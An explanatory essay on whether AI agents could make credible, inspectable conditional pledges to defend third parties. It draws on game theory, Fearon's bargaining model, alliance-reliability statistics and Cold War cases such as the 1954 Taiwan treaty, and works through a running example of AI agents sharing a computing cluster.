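# Verifiable conditional commitments by AI systems to defend third parties

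## What a defence pledge is and why the pledges of states are doubted

A defence pledge is a promise to intervene on another party's behalf if a stated condition is met, usually an attack on that party. Governments have written such promises into alliance treaties for centuries, and political scientists have long argued about when an enemy believes them. AI systems that act for people, firms or states could make the same kind of pledge. In principle, they could also open their decision procedures to inspection, which no foreign minister can do, so that a potential attacker could check how they would respond. Whether this would make AI pledges more believable than those of states depends on why people doubt states' pledges.

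A small, non-military case shows most of the problem. Three firms rent a computing cluster together, and each holds a third of the processors. Each firm has an AI agent (a program that acts for it with little supervision) to schedule its jobs, and every agent has the technical access to take over the other firms' processors. One firm is late with a product, and its agent could seize a second firm's share for a week. The third firm runs the storage service that the other two depend on. Its agent announces that whoever seizes another's share will lose access to storage until they return it.

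The firm that may seize the processors is the *challenger*. The neighbour whose share is at risk is the *protégé*, and the storage firm, which makes the pledge, is the *defender*. Each firm is its agent's *principal*, meaning the party the agent acts for. The *trigger* is the event that obliges the defender to act, here the seizure. The roles can change from week to week because the announcement covers any seizure, including one by the current protégé.

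Suppose the challenger gains $50,000 from a week with the extra processors and loses $200,000 if its storage stops. If it believes the pledge, it leaves the neighbour alone. If it seizes the share anyway, cutting off its storage costs the defender $30,000 in lost fees, while letting the seizure stand costs the defender only $10,000 in disruption to the cluster. A defender that considers only its own finances at that point does nothing, because that is cheaper. The challenger can work this out in advance, so it seizes the share.

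The defender made the pledge in good faith, and it would have lost nothing if the challenger had believed it. But its wish to be the sort of party that retaliates lasts only until it has to do so.

Game theorists identify this problem with a refinement called subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires each player's plan to remain their best choice from every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. The pledge to cut off storage fails that test. The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 research agenda on conflict between AI systems describes the same failure for threats in general, since once the target of a one-off threat has refused to give in, the threatener has no reason left to carry it out. The agenda also describes some ways around the problem. A party that deals with the same others repeatedly can build a record of keeping its word. People also carry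 out threats at a loss to themselves even in one-off encounters. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a division of money and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, yet people typically refuse unfair offers and lose the money they were offered. AI systems that learned their habits from humans might do likewise, though that is a weak basis for a pledge. A party can also remove its option of backing down, or attach a penalty to it.

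The word "commitment" refers to that last remedy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is *credible* when others believe that the party will follow through. A defender whose software will cut off any thief has made a commitment, but it won't deter anyone if nobody else can examine the software. Deterrence is also possible without a commitment, if the defender bluffs well.

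Pledges to defend third parties are harder to believe than most. Benson points out in *Constructing International Security* that few people doubt a leader's resolve to fight for his or her own country. It is harder to believe that a country will fight for another one when it could stay safe by staying out. The storage firm could also stay safe by staying out, since nobody has touched its processors.

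### Tying hands and sinking costs

The classic answer comes from Thomas Schelling, who wrote in a 1960 book that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself" (quoted in his later reminiscence, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*). The storage firm's promise is worthless because the firm remains free to choose later, so it should want to give up some of that freedom.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that a leader can use to back up his or her words. A leader *ties hands* by arranging to suffer later if he or she fails to follow through. Fearon's main example is the "audience cost", the punishment that voters or other domestic groups inflict on a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down. A leader *sinks costs* by spending resources now, for instance on mobilising troops, that he or she cannot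 recover whatever he or she does later.

The two work differently. In the computing case, the storage firm could tie its hands by leaving a deposit of 40 with a neutral party, to be forfeited if the firm doesn't respond to a seizure. Doing nothing would then cost it 50 (10 in disruption plus the deposit), while cutting off the challenger would still cost 30. The firm now prefers to keep its word, and the challenger can see this. If no seizure happens, the firm gets the deposit back and the arrangement has cost it almost nothing.

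Sinking costs gives the challenger evidence about who is making the promise, but does not change the defender's later choice. Suppose the challenger cannot tell which of two storage firms it faces. One would lose only 10 from a seizure, as before. The other builds its own product on the protégé's results and would lose 50, so it would cut off the challenger even without a deposit. Publicly spending 20 that it cannot recover is worthwhile for the firm with 50 at stake, because being believed saves it the 30 that a cut-off would cost, but not for the firm with 10 at stake, which would save only 10. A challenger that sees the defender spend the 20 can therefore infer which firm it faces.

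Real measures seldom work in only one of these ways. Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising an army works in both, because the state pays for it whatever happens, and it also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive later. Bluffing is possible in his model, though not in models where a signal works in only one way. An AI defender that bought equipment to make a cut-off cheaper would also be sending a signal that works in both ways.

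Audience costs apply poorly to an AI agent. It has no voters to answer to. Its principal may have customers who would object to a broken promise, but they may never hear of it. An AI pledge would need some other penalty for backing down, or a design that makes backing down impossible.

### How often allies fight when called on

Benson sorted 259 alliances, all formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally, by what the members had promised. In 74, the defender promised to fight for its ally no matter what. In 139, it promised to fight only if a country outside the alliance started the conflict. The other 46 were ambiguous, in that no member had an automatic duty to join a war. More than half therefore had the same conditional form as the storage agent's announcement, with a trigger that depends on who started the conflict.

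Some of the ambiguity in states' pledges is deliberate, so defenders themselves create part of the doubt. In its 1954 treaty with the Chinese Nationalists, the United States promised to defend Taiwan and the Pescadores but left open what it would do about small islands close to the mainland, such as Quemoy, which Communist forces were shelling. Members of Eisenhower's administration feared that a firm promise there would let the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, pull them into a war with mainland China. Economists use the term moral hazard for the general worry that a protégé who feels protected will take more risks. Benson argues that vagueness is sometimes the better policy, though the usual view is that it is a mistake. The standard example of that mistake is Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign minister who in July 1914 would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give France and Russia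 a firm guarantee.

Statistical studies in the 1980s found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this figure was wrong, or at least measured the wrong thing, because many treaties apply only against a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many never require anyone to fight. When they compared what each ally did with what it had promised, they found that 74.5 per cent of alliances were reliable.

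Whether a state has broken a defence pledge depends on the pledge's wording. Under the South-East Asian pact known as SEATO, American obligations covered only communist aggression, as Storm (2023) notes in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The pact therefore did not oblige the United States to help Pakistan, a member, in its 1971 war with India. A count of broken pledges that ignored this condition would wrongly include the case.

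Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), whose results Storm reports, used the method of Leeds and her colleagues but extended the period from 1816–1945 to 1816–2003. They found that allies kept their commitments only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent in the earlier count. For defence pacts, the figure was only 41.18 per cent. The overall drop therefore comes mostly from adding the decades after the Second World War.

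Storm's figures allow a rough estimate of how sharp the break is. She gives 59 occasions before 1945 on which a war triggered an alliance's obligations in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, and 43 from 1945 on. She also cites a figure of 13.95 per cent for defence alliances without saying what period it covers. That percentage equals 6 out of 43, and 41.18 per cent equals 42 out of 102. If this reading is right, allies kept 36 of 59 defence pledges before 1945 (61 per cent) and 6 of 43 afterwards. This is arithmetic on published percentages and could be mistaken, but the numbers match closely. It also suggests that 74.5 per cent overstates how often allies kept defence pledges even in the earlier period, since that figure includes non-aggression pacts, which are presumably easier to keep than promises to go to war for an ally.

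Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's coding probably overstates how faithless states became. It counts a state as having helped its ally only if the state contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. Arms, bases and even limited uses of force do not count. By this standard the United States has not honoured a single alliance since 1945. Storm reviews the American cases and finds five in which a defence obligation arguably applied. Two of them come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, in which the United States had promised to defend both sides and could not have fought for one without breaking its promise to the other. Most American treaties of the period also bind each party only to "act" against the common danger in line with its constitution, without specifying what action.

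The most recent estimate of reliability is higher. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) estimates from updated data that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war across two hundred years. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attributes the low figure for those alliances to a handful of closely related cases.

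These percentages don't measure the chance that an untested defender would fight. War tests a pledge only after deterrence has failed, and a sensible challenger chooses a protégé whose defender seems unreliable. Storm calculates that war tested only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, against 53 per cent in the earlier period. Pledges that prevented war are missing from the data. The true intervention probability (the chance that a defender joins if fighting breaks out) is therefore likely higher for the average alliance than for those tested in war, but nobody has established by how much.

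Nieman and Gibler, writing for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, report that whether a state honours a defence pledge depends on the strategic situation and on its opportunities to renege. Democracy and shared values do not explain the difference. The hope for AI is that a machine might be built with fewer opportunities to renege.

### Whether AI systems could commit better

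The optimistic case for AI pledges is that an AI system is a program, and others can read programs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) suggests that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their inner workings legible to one another and at making complex conditional commitments. Theorists have shown that programs which read each other's code can sustain cooperation where ordinary players would betray each other, a result known as program equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues add that AI agents could themselves serve as commitment devices and carry out actions under conditions too intricate for an ordinary contract. They give the example of a system that binds itself to erase what somebody tells it in confidence, which a person cannot do. If this holds for defence, a challenger could read the rule that cuts off the storage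 instead of guessing at the defender's resolve.

The doubts come largely from the same people. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their results as an upper bound on what agents could achieve and wrote in 2023 that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. Hammond and colleagues noted two years later that mutual transparency of this kind had yet to find practical applications. They also expect AI agents to start with less trust than people do, because such agents can deceive and hide what they do, and because whoever deploys them can easily create or delete them. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda points out that AI systems lack the signals that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger, which make a threat convincing without a contract. It adds that two robots may show each other their code, but the code does not prove that its output controls the finger on the button. In the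 computing case, the challenger could read every line of the storage agent's program and still not know whether that program controls the storage, or whether the storage firm would overrule it. Believing an AI agent's pledge requires trust in both the agent and its principal, whereas believing a state's pledge requires trust in only one government.

Very little published work deals with AI pledges to defend third parties. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda called the game theory of mutually transparent programs a field "in its infancy" in 2019, and noted that most of it concerned two players who meet once. A defence pledge needs at least three players, and they do not all move at the same time. The chapter on commitment by Hammond and colleagues is more about trust, extortion and automated retaliation than about protecting others. Judging an AI defence pledge therefore means drawing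 on the study of alliances and on computer science. Findings from either field may not apply to AI pledges, because the alliance figures describe governments that could change their minds and the theorems describe programs that had no principal to overrule them.

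## Working out what the pledge changes for the two disputants

In the storage example, the pledge either stopped the seizure or failed to. Many disputes can also end in a compromise, where the challenger asks for part of what it wants and the protégé gives up part of what it has to avoid a fight. A defence pledge then changes the terms of the deal as well as the chance of an attack. Political scientists usually study such disputes with the bargaining model of war, which originally had no defender.

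### Bargaining without a defender

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Whatever division a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid those losses. An explanation of why rational parties fight must therefore include what kept them from reaching a deal, as well as what they hoped to gain.

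The challenger holds a share of a good of size 1, which could be territory, a market or a pool of processors, and the protégé holds the rest. If they fight, the challenger wins the whole good with chance p and otherwise ends up with nothing. Whoever wins, the challenger loses a by fighting and the protégé loses b, in the same units as the good. On average, fighting is worth p − a to the challenger, which prefers any larger share to a fight. Fighting is worth 1 − p − b to the protégé, which prefers any deal that leaves the challenger with less than p + b. The challenger's shares between p − a and p + b make up the *bargaining range*, the divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + b, so it exists whenever a + b is positive.

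Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The result needs three assumptions: there is some true chance of victory, even if the parties disagree about it; neither party prefers a gamble to a sure share of the same average value; and the good is divisible. The last assumption looks the most doubtful, but Fearon replies that parties can usually compensate each other, bring in other issues or take turns. He mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. Unlike processors, a trade secret is not easy to divide, but its owner might still accept money for it.

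The example used in the rest of the analysis has invented numbers. The challenger now holds 0.3 of the good. If the two disputants fight alone, the challenger wins with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 0.1. The bargaining range for the challenger's share therefore runs from 0.5 to 0.7. The challenger would average 0.5 from a fight, more than it holds now, so its threat to fight is believable. The protégé would give up as much as 0.4 of the good, more than half of what it holds, to avoid a fight.

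### Adding the defender

Suppose a defender joins the fight with probability q, and the challenger's chance of beating both opponents is only p′. The challenger's overall chance of winning is then (1 − q)p + qp′, or p − q(p − p′). The bargaining range runs from that figure minus a to that figure plus b.

Let p′ be 0.1. The challenger's overall chance is then 0.6 − 0.5q, and the range for its share runs from 0.5 − 0.5q to 0.7 − 0.5q.

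| Intervention probability (q) | Challenger's chance of winning | Bargaining range for its share | Who gains by fighting over the present 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Challenger |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Challenger |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Nobody (challenger breaks even) |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Nobody |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Nobody (protégé breaks even) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | Protégé |

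The pledge moves the range in the protégé's favour without changing its width of 0.2. The present division survives only if q lies between 0.4 and 0.8. For a present share s, the lower limit is (p − a − s)/(p − p′) and the upper limit is (p + b − s)/(p − p′).

If the pledge's reliability is below 0.4, the challenger can still get more by fighting or threatening to. Above 0.8, the protégé wants a larger share. If the defender were certain to come, the protégé would average 0.8 from a fight, more than the 0.7 it holds now, and the challenger would average nothing. The protégé could then demand more, and the challenger would have little choice but to give way. A perfectly reliable pledge therefore upsets the division it was meant to protect, unless its wording denies the protégé help in a fight the protégé causes.

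These limits assume that the division can change only by agreement or by fighting. In Fearon's own model, the challenger takes what it likes, and the other side must then choose between fighting and accepting the loss. (He notes that Robert Powell had analysed a version in which both sides must agree to any change.) At q = 0.6, for example, the challenger would average only 0.2 from a fight, so it would not start one, but it could still raise its share from 0.3 to 0.4 because the protégé would do no better by fighting over the loss. If such grabs are possible and the defender acts only once fighting has begun, the protégé needs a q of at least 0.8 to keep everything it has. The rest of the analysis assumes change by agreement or by fighting, except where it mentions grabs.

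### When the disputants disagree about the defender

If both disputants know q, some deal is always available in this model, so they never need to fight. The pledge then affects only how much each side gets. When the two sides estimate q differently, the pledge also affects whether they fight.

The least the challenger will accept depends on its own estimate of q, and the most the protégé will concede depends on the protégé's estimate. Suppose the challenger puts q at 0.2 and the protégé puts it at 0.7. The challenger expects to average 0.4 from a fight, so it insists on at least that much. The protégé expects to do well enough in a fight that it will concede at most 0.35, so no division satisfies both.

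In general, the range disappears when the protégé's estimate exceeds the challenger's by more than (a + b)/(p − p′), which is 0.4 here. The more the defender's help would change the outcome, the smaller the disagreement that can cause a war. If the defender could only reduce the challenger's chance from 0.6 to 0.4, the threshold would be 1, and no disagreement about q could remove the range. In this model, a challenger that overestimates q doesn't fight as a result, but settles for less than it could have had.

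Disagreement of this kind is plausible because the defender's intentions are private. Fearon writes that leaders may know the intentions of third states when their opponents do not, and that states often know better than others what an ally will fight for. The challenger can't resolve the disagreement just by asking the protégé. If the protégé loses nothing by claiming strong backing, it will do so whether or not it has any, and the challenger will learn nothing from the claim.

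Asking a third party what it would do can work badly, as the July crisis of 1914 shows. On 26 July, the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia in a war. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, feared that Britain and France would promise Russia support just to keep its friendship, perhaps believing that Germany was bluffing. He also avoided asking London directly what it would do, partly because pointed questions might have revealed how far Germany was backing Austria. Fearon suggests that Grey, the British foreign secretary, may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder.

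Scholars disagree about whether fully rational parties could stay this far apart. Each should realise that the other may know something it doesn't. If a protégé refuses every concession, the challenger ought to suspect that the protégé has good reason to expect help, and to raise its own estimate of q. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, replies that a party may be willing to fight because it has good news about its chances, or because it cares so much about the issue that it would fight even with poor ones. An opponent that sees only the willingness cannot tell which. Likewise, a protégé that refuses every concession might have a firm promise from its defender, or it might care that much about the issue. Debs's argument is about the balance of power in general, but it seems to apply to estimates of q as well.

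A secret pledge creates the dangerous kind of disagreement because it raises the protégé's estimate and leaves the challenger's unchanged. Yet according to Bils and Smith (2025), in *The logic of secret alliances*, secret alliances were the norm before the First World War and had almost vanished by the Cold War. In their model, this happened because a world with two blocs left less doubt about who was on whose side, and because nuclear weapons made alliances much better deterrents, so there was less to gain from hiding them. Open alliances can leave doubts too. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* warns that an unreliable partner can create conflicting expectations about an alliance's strength and so make deterrence more likely to fail.

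If both disputants could inspect the defender's program and learn the true q, their estimates would coincide and the bargaining range would return. If q turns out to be 0.7, the range runs from 0.15 to 0.35, the challenger sees that attacking would leave it worse off, and the present division holds. If q turns out to be 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Verification prevents the war in this case too, but the protégé learns that it has less protection than it thought and has to give up at least 0.1 of the good.

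Inspection also avoids a risk that can come with the costly signals states use. Fearon points out that a state may choose to run a real risk of war, for instance by mobilising troops, to show that it would fight. Inspecting the defender's program carries no such risk, provided that the program determines what the defender will do.

Some defenders would be better off without inspection. If the challenger believes that q is 0.6 when it is really 0, the challenger leaves the protégé alone, and an inspection would end that deterrence. A bluffing defender therefore has a strong reason to call its code confidential, and a challenger may infer from such a claim that the defender might be bluffing.

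### What the pledge costs the defender

So far q has been a given number, but whether the defender intervenes depends on its own interests. Suppose it loses 0.25 by intervening and gains 0.10 because it prefers the protégé to win. If it is still free to choose, it stays out, like the storage firm without its deposit. The challenger therefore sets q at 0, and the range is again 0.5 to 0.7.

A defender bound by its pledge loses 0.15 when it has to fight and nothing when the pledge deters the attack. If deterrence failed in one dispute out of ten, the average loss would be 0.015 per dispute, which many defenders would accept to keep a protégé intact. A penalty above 0.15 for staying out, such as a forfeited deposit, would be enough to bind the defender.

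Binding the defender completely raises q to 1, though, and at that level the protégé starts to demand more. Benson (2012) addresses this problem in *A Theory of Commitment Design*, using a version of Fearon's model in which the defender first chooses a type of commitment and later decides how much help to send. He argues that an ambiguous or probabilistic commitment can restrain both disputants, because neither can be sure what the defender will choose. In the running example, a q of 0.6 has this effect.

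Governments usually create such uncertainty by being vague, which leaves each side to form its own estimate of q. This is how the estimates come to differ by more than 0.4. A program could instead draw lots, with odds that both disputants could read. This might keep the restraint Benson describes without the disagreement about q. That is an inference from his argument and the arithmetic above, and it would require a defender willing to let chance decide whether it goes to war.

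### How other models treat the defender

The simple model takes q as given, whereas Alastair Smith's 1995 model of alliances treats reliability as something to explain. *A Winning Proposition*, Long's study of why states break their alliances, reports that in Smith's model an alliance's expected reliability affects both the attacker's decision to attack and the target's decision to resist, just as q affects both ends of the bargaining range. But Smith's model also implies that nearly all alliances should prove reliable, because states form only those that benefit them. Smith attributes the broken ones to attackers' tendency, noted earlier, to pick unreliable alliances. Unlike the reliability of Smith's states, a bound AI defender's q would come from its program and the penalties attached to it, even when its interests at the time favoured breaking the pledge.

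A challenger may also be able to influence q through what it demands. In Suzanne Werner's *Deterring Intervention* (2000), the attacker chooses the stakes of the war and can limit its aims to keep a third party out. In Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin's model of disputes over natural resources, a more valuable resource tempts the predator more but also gives a powerful third party more reason to side with the owner. If the third party's incentives are strong enough, the chance of conflict first rises with the resource's value and then falls. Treating q as fixed ignores how the stakes affect intervention. If a defender responds only to large losses, a challenger could take a small slice and come back later for another. It could plan the slices more precisely if it could read the threshold in the defender's code.

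The example also overstates how aggressive a fully protected protégé must be. *Target Concessions in the Shadow of Intervention* (Yuen 2009) finds that targets still make concessions when intervention is certain, and that interveners do not always embolden the parties they help. In the model, intervention mainly deters larger demands, so the target loses less. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay 2013) adds that the protégé makes these concessions when its own costs of fighting are high enough.

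The running example reproduces this result if the protégé's cost of fighting rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the challenger can grab what it wants, as in Fearon's version. The protégé would then tolerate a challenger's share of up to 0.9 without a defender, but only up to 0.4 with a defender that is certain to come. It still gives up 0.1 of the good, because fighting would hurt it more than that, but the defender has saved it from losing another 0.5. Whether a reliable pledge makes the protégé greedy therefore depends heavily on how much the protégé would suffer in a fight.

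Benson and colleagues go further and argue that emboldening the protégé can be useful. In their model, a challenger decides whether to threaten a target, which can then give in or fight. An ally has promised to transfer resources to the target if there is a war. In the basic version, this aid makes fighting less painful for the target without changing who wins. The target becomes more likely to resist, and a challenger that expects resistance may not make the threat. An ally that never fights could therefore deter an attack by promising something close to an insurance payment. An AI system would find that promise much easier to keep than a promise to fight.

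Compensation would not deter the challenger with the numbers used here. The challenger averages 0.5 from fighting the protégé alone, which is more than its present 0.3, so it gains even if the protégé resists. Compensation deters only a challenger that would be worse off fighting and expects the protégé to give in. To deter any other challenger, the defender has to reduce the challenger's chance of winning.

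How far it reduces that chance depends on how much help it sends, which the example treats as fixed. Alliance partners have often bargained over the amount. Benson and colleagues cite a 1656 treaty in which Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses in return for 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery. An AI defender could likewise choose both p′ and q, and a smaller contribution would allow more disagreement about whether it will come.

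The pledge may also change the costs of fighting. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, which studies how the expectation of outside help affects decisions to arm, settle and fight, finds that interventions which indiscriminately make war less destructive also make conflict more likely. The simple model doesn't include an arms build-up, but it hints at why less costly wars can be more likely. If both sides' costs fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the bargaining range would be half as wide, and a difference of 0.2 between their estimates of q would be enough to close it.

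The most serious omission is time, since the example assumes the pledge is already in force when the dispute begins. Suppose the challenger learns today that a pledge with a q of 0.6 will take effect next month. If it fights now, it faces the protégé alone and averages 0.5. If it waits, it averages only 0.2 from a fight and will probably have to settle for its present 0.3. Unless somebody makes it a better offer, it should attack before the pledge takes effect.

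Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances so rarely provoke preventive wars of this kind. They argue that the prospective allies can keep their enemy from attacking by making concessions, but only if the alliance is limited in how much power it adds or how quickly it takes effect. They find that this happened in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and in some rounds of NATO expansion. An AI pledge might avoid the problem if it took effect as soon as anyone heard of it, since the challenger would have no time to strike first. But a pledge that others must inspect before they believe it will probably be public for a while before it deters anyone, and during that time the protégé is in more danger than if nobody had offered to defend it.

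## Writing the condition that triggers the defence

So far the defender has been equally likely to help the protégé whichever side started the fight. The wording of a pledge can change that. *A Typology of Third-Party Commitments* (Benson 2012) reduces all such pledges to the form "if x then y", where x is the condition and y is the help. The help can be everything the defender has, a fixed amount, or only a possibility. The condition can range from any conflict to an attack by one particular adversary. In the storage firm's announcement, x is the seizure of another firm's processors and y is the loss of storage until the thief returns them.

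### Unconditional, conditional and probabilistic clauses

The labels of the three types can mislead, because even an "unconditional" pledge usually has some limits. Britain and Poland signed one a week before the German invasion of 1939. Each promised full support if Germany attacked the other, became a "clear menace", or indirectly threatened the other's independence in a way the other thought vital to resist. Poland's own judgement could therefore bring Britain into a war. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, classes this pledge as unconditional because it did not depend on any specific act by Germany.

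A conditional pledge names the act that triggers the defence, normally an attack by the adversary. The defender has no obligation if its protégé was trying to change the status quo.

Under a probabilistic pledge, the defender may stay out even after an attack. Some treaties leave the decision to a legislature. Others cover only "unprovoked" attacks, as the Triple Alliance of 1882 between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy did. Benson counts that clause as probabilistic rather than as an ordinary condition, because each member could judge for itself whether its ally had provoked the war. Who decides whether x has happened can therefore matter as much as how x is defined.

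Benson compared how often states with each type of alliance became the target of a military dispute between 1816 and 2000. If a state had no alliance, the predicted chance that a particular other state would start a dispute with it in a given year was 0.63 per cent. That chance was 18 per cent lower if the state had a conditional pledge and 25 per cent higher if it had an unconditional one. Probabilistic pledges had no clear effect. The clearest benefit was for weak states with a conditional pledge from a major power, which were 39 per cent less likely to suffer a violent attack.

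These figures favour conditional pledges, but they show only a correlation. Benson suggests that states may sign unconditional pledges when they already expect a war, in which case the danger of war led to the pledge. An unconditional pledge may also frighten the adversary into striking first, because it allows the allies to strike first.

### Why the United States kept its enemy guessing

The usual reason for limiting a pledge is moral hazard. A driver with full insurance, for example, may take less care because somebody else will pay for the damage. The protégé in the running example likewise has reason to demand more once it is certain of help. Benson (2012), in *Evidence of Moral Hazard in Military Alliances*, derives the same tendency for leaders who expect a defender's help. Banka (2025), in *Dangerous allies?*, notes that critics of American alliances have long suspected the Baltic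 states in particular of moral hazard.

The United States had this worry about Chiang Kai-shek, so it left its promise over Quemoy vague. Article 6 of the *Mutual Defense Treaty between the United States of America and the Republic of China* (1954) names Taiwan and the Pescadores, then extends the treaty to "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". It does not name Quemoy or the other islands near the mainland, so the treaty would cover them only if both governments agreed.

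American officials wanted the gap. On the day of the signing, the president's press secretary recorded Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's advice about the islands: "Let's keep the Reds guessing". Dulles thought the United States would probably help to defend them if that became part of defending Taiwan, but he didn't want a clear statement (Hagerty, 1954, *Extracts From the Diary of James C Hagerty*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954), who headed the American armed services, also thought that the last sentence of Article 6 should create doubt among the Communists. The next article let the United States station forces around Taiwan and the Pescadores "as may be required for their defense", and the Joint Chiefs objected to this phrase because they feared it would remove the doubt and invite an attack on the offshore islands. Their objection reached Dulles after he had signed, and he replied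 that no real harm had been done.

Benson argues that if Washington had promised to defend the islands only if the Communists attacked first, it would have struggled to tell who had started a fight there. The islands lay scattered along a long coast, a few miles from the mainland, and served as bases for constant skirmishing. Chiang could have provoked a fight and then asked for help.

The United States also restrained Chiang directly. Dulles (1954), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, set out a draft note under which neither government would use force from Taiwan or the islands without the other's agreement, except in emergency self-defence. Benson describes the notes as secret and as leaving American help to American discretion, but the draft reads more like a veto over Chiang's attacks. The secrecy cannot have lasted long either, because the governments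 exchanged the notes on 10 December and the treaty went to the Senate with its accompanying papers on 6 January, according to the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* (1955). An AI defender could similarly make its help conditional on the protégé not having used force without permission.

Ambiguity did not save all the islands. Taiwan Today recounts that about a thousand defenders held Yikiangshan for three days before Communist forces overwhelmed them, around the time the treaty was before Congress. Congress then authorised the president to use force in the area, and American aircraft carriers covered the evacuation of the Dachens, another island group, as Bevin Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* describes. Nobody can tell from one crisis whether a firmer promise would have saved Yikiangshan or started the war that Dulles wanted to avoid.

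Schelling thought the treatment of Quemoy was a mistake, arguing that any loophole the enemy can see makes a threat less believable. Benson replies that this overlooks the protégé, which can also see the loophole and has to behave more carefully because of it. Benson (2012), in *Testing the Implications for Alliance Design*, predicts probabilistic pledges where the allies want different things and where a strong defender protects a weak protégé, both of which were true in 1954.

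A strong defender might instead promise limited help, enough to deter the challenger but not enough to embolden the protégé. Benson doubts that others would believe the limit, because a defender that has joined a war badly wants to win it. A program with a fixed budget might keep to such a limit more easily than a government, provided its principal couldn't raise the budget during the conflict.

### When an emboldened protégé prevents a fight

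Benson and colleagues reach a nearly opposite conclusion about moral hazard using the earlier model, in which an ally promises to aid a target if war breaks out. Let x be the stake that the target gives up if it yields to a threat, t the value of the aid, p the challenger's chance of winning, and a and b the two sides' costs of fighting. The payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Challenger's payoff | Target's payoff |
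|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 1 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | x | 1 − x |
| Threat, and the target fights | p − a | 1 − p − b + t |

The target knows its own cost of fighting, b, while the challenger knows only how likely each possible cost is. Comparing the last two rows shows that the target fights if b is no more than x − p + t. More aid therefore makes the target more willing to fight, which is moral hazard in the ordinary sense.

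This can keep the peace, as an invented example shows. The stake is 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning is 0.2 and its cost of fighting is 0.3. The target's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without an ally, the target fights 30 per cent of the time. The challenger loses 0.1 on average if the target fights and gains 0.5 if it gives in, so a threat is worth 0.32 to the challenger. With aid of 0.54, the target fights 84 per cent of the time, and the value of a threat falls to slightly below zero. The challenger therefore makes no threat, so there is no war and the ally never has to provide the aid.

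Promising too little aid to deter the challenger makes war more likely. With aid of 0.3, the target fights 60 per cent of the time, but a threat is still worth 0.14 to the challenger, so the challenger makes it and the chance of war doubles. Benson and colleagues prove that two allies who can each protect the other in this way will always agree on enough aid to deter the challenger.

Now suppose fighting costs the challenger only 0.1. It then gains even from a war, so aid alone cannot deter it. Aid of 0.7 would make the target certain to fight, raising the chance of war from 30 to 100 per cent. Benson and colleagues find that two targets in this position form no alliance, since each would be giving aid in wars that its own promise had caused. The result is more favourable if the aid also improves the target's chance of winning by more than it costs the ally.

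They use a mixture of the two situations to explain the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893. Russia thought the alliance alone would deter Germany from attacking Russia, but neither ally expected it alone to deter an attack on France. Russia therefore had to offer France a great deal to get the alliance, and promised 700,000 to 800,000 troops, about half its fighting force.

In this game the target can respond to a threat but cannot make demands or start a fight, so emboldening it only makes it resist more. The protégé in the running example can also make demands and start fights. It seems, then, that a defender should try to embolden its protégé to resist without emboldening it to attack, though this is an inference from the two models. A pledge that depends on who attacked is one way to attempt this.

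### When the defender blames the wrong party

Suppose the defender always knows who started a fight and promises to help the protégé if and only if the challenger did. A challenger that attacks then faces two opponents and gets 0 on average, down from the 0.3 it holds now. A protégé that attacks fights alone and gets 0.3 on average, down from 0.7, so neither has any reason to attack. The defender can therefore be completely reliable without tempting the protégé to attack, which was impossible when it helped regardless of who started the fight.

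Real defenders make mistakes, so let r be the chance that the defender recognises a real attack by the challenger, and let f be the chance that it blames the challenger for a fight the protégé provoked. The challenger's average payoff from attacking is 0.5 − 0.5r, so deterrence holds as long as r is at least 0.4. The protégé's average payoff from a provocation is 0.3 + 0.5f, so it gains only if f is above 0.8.

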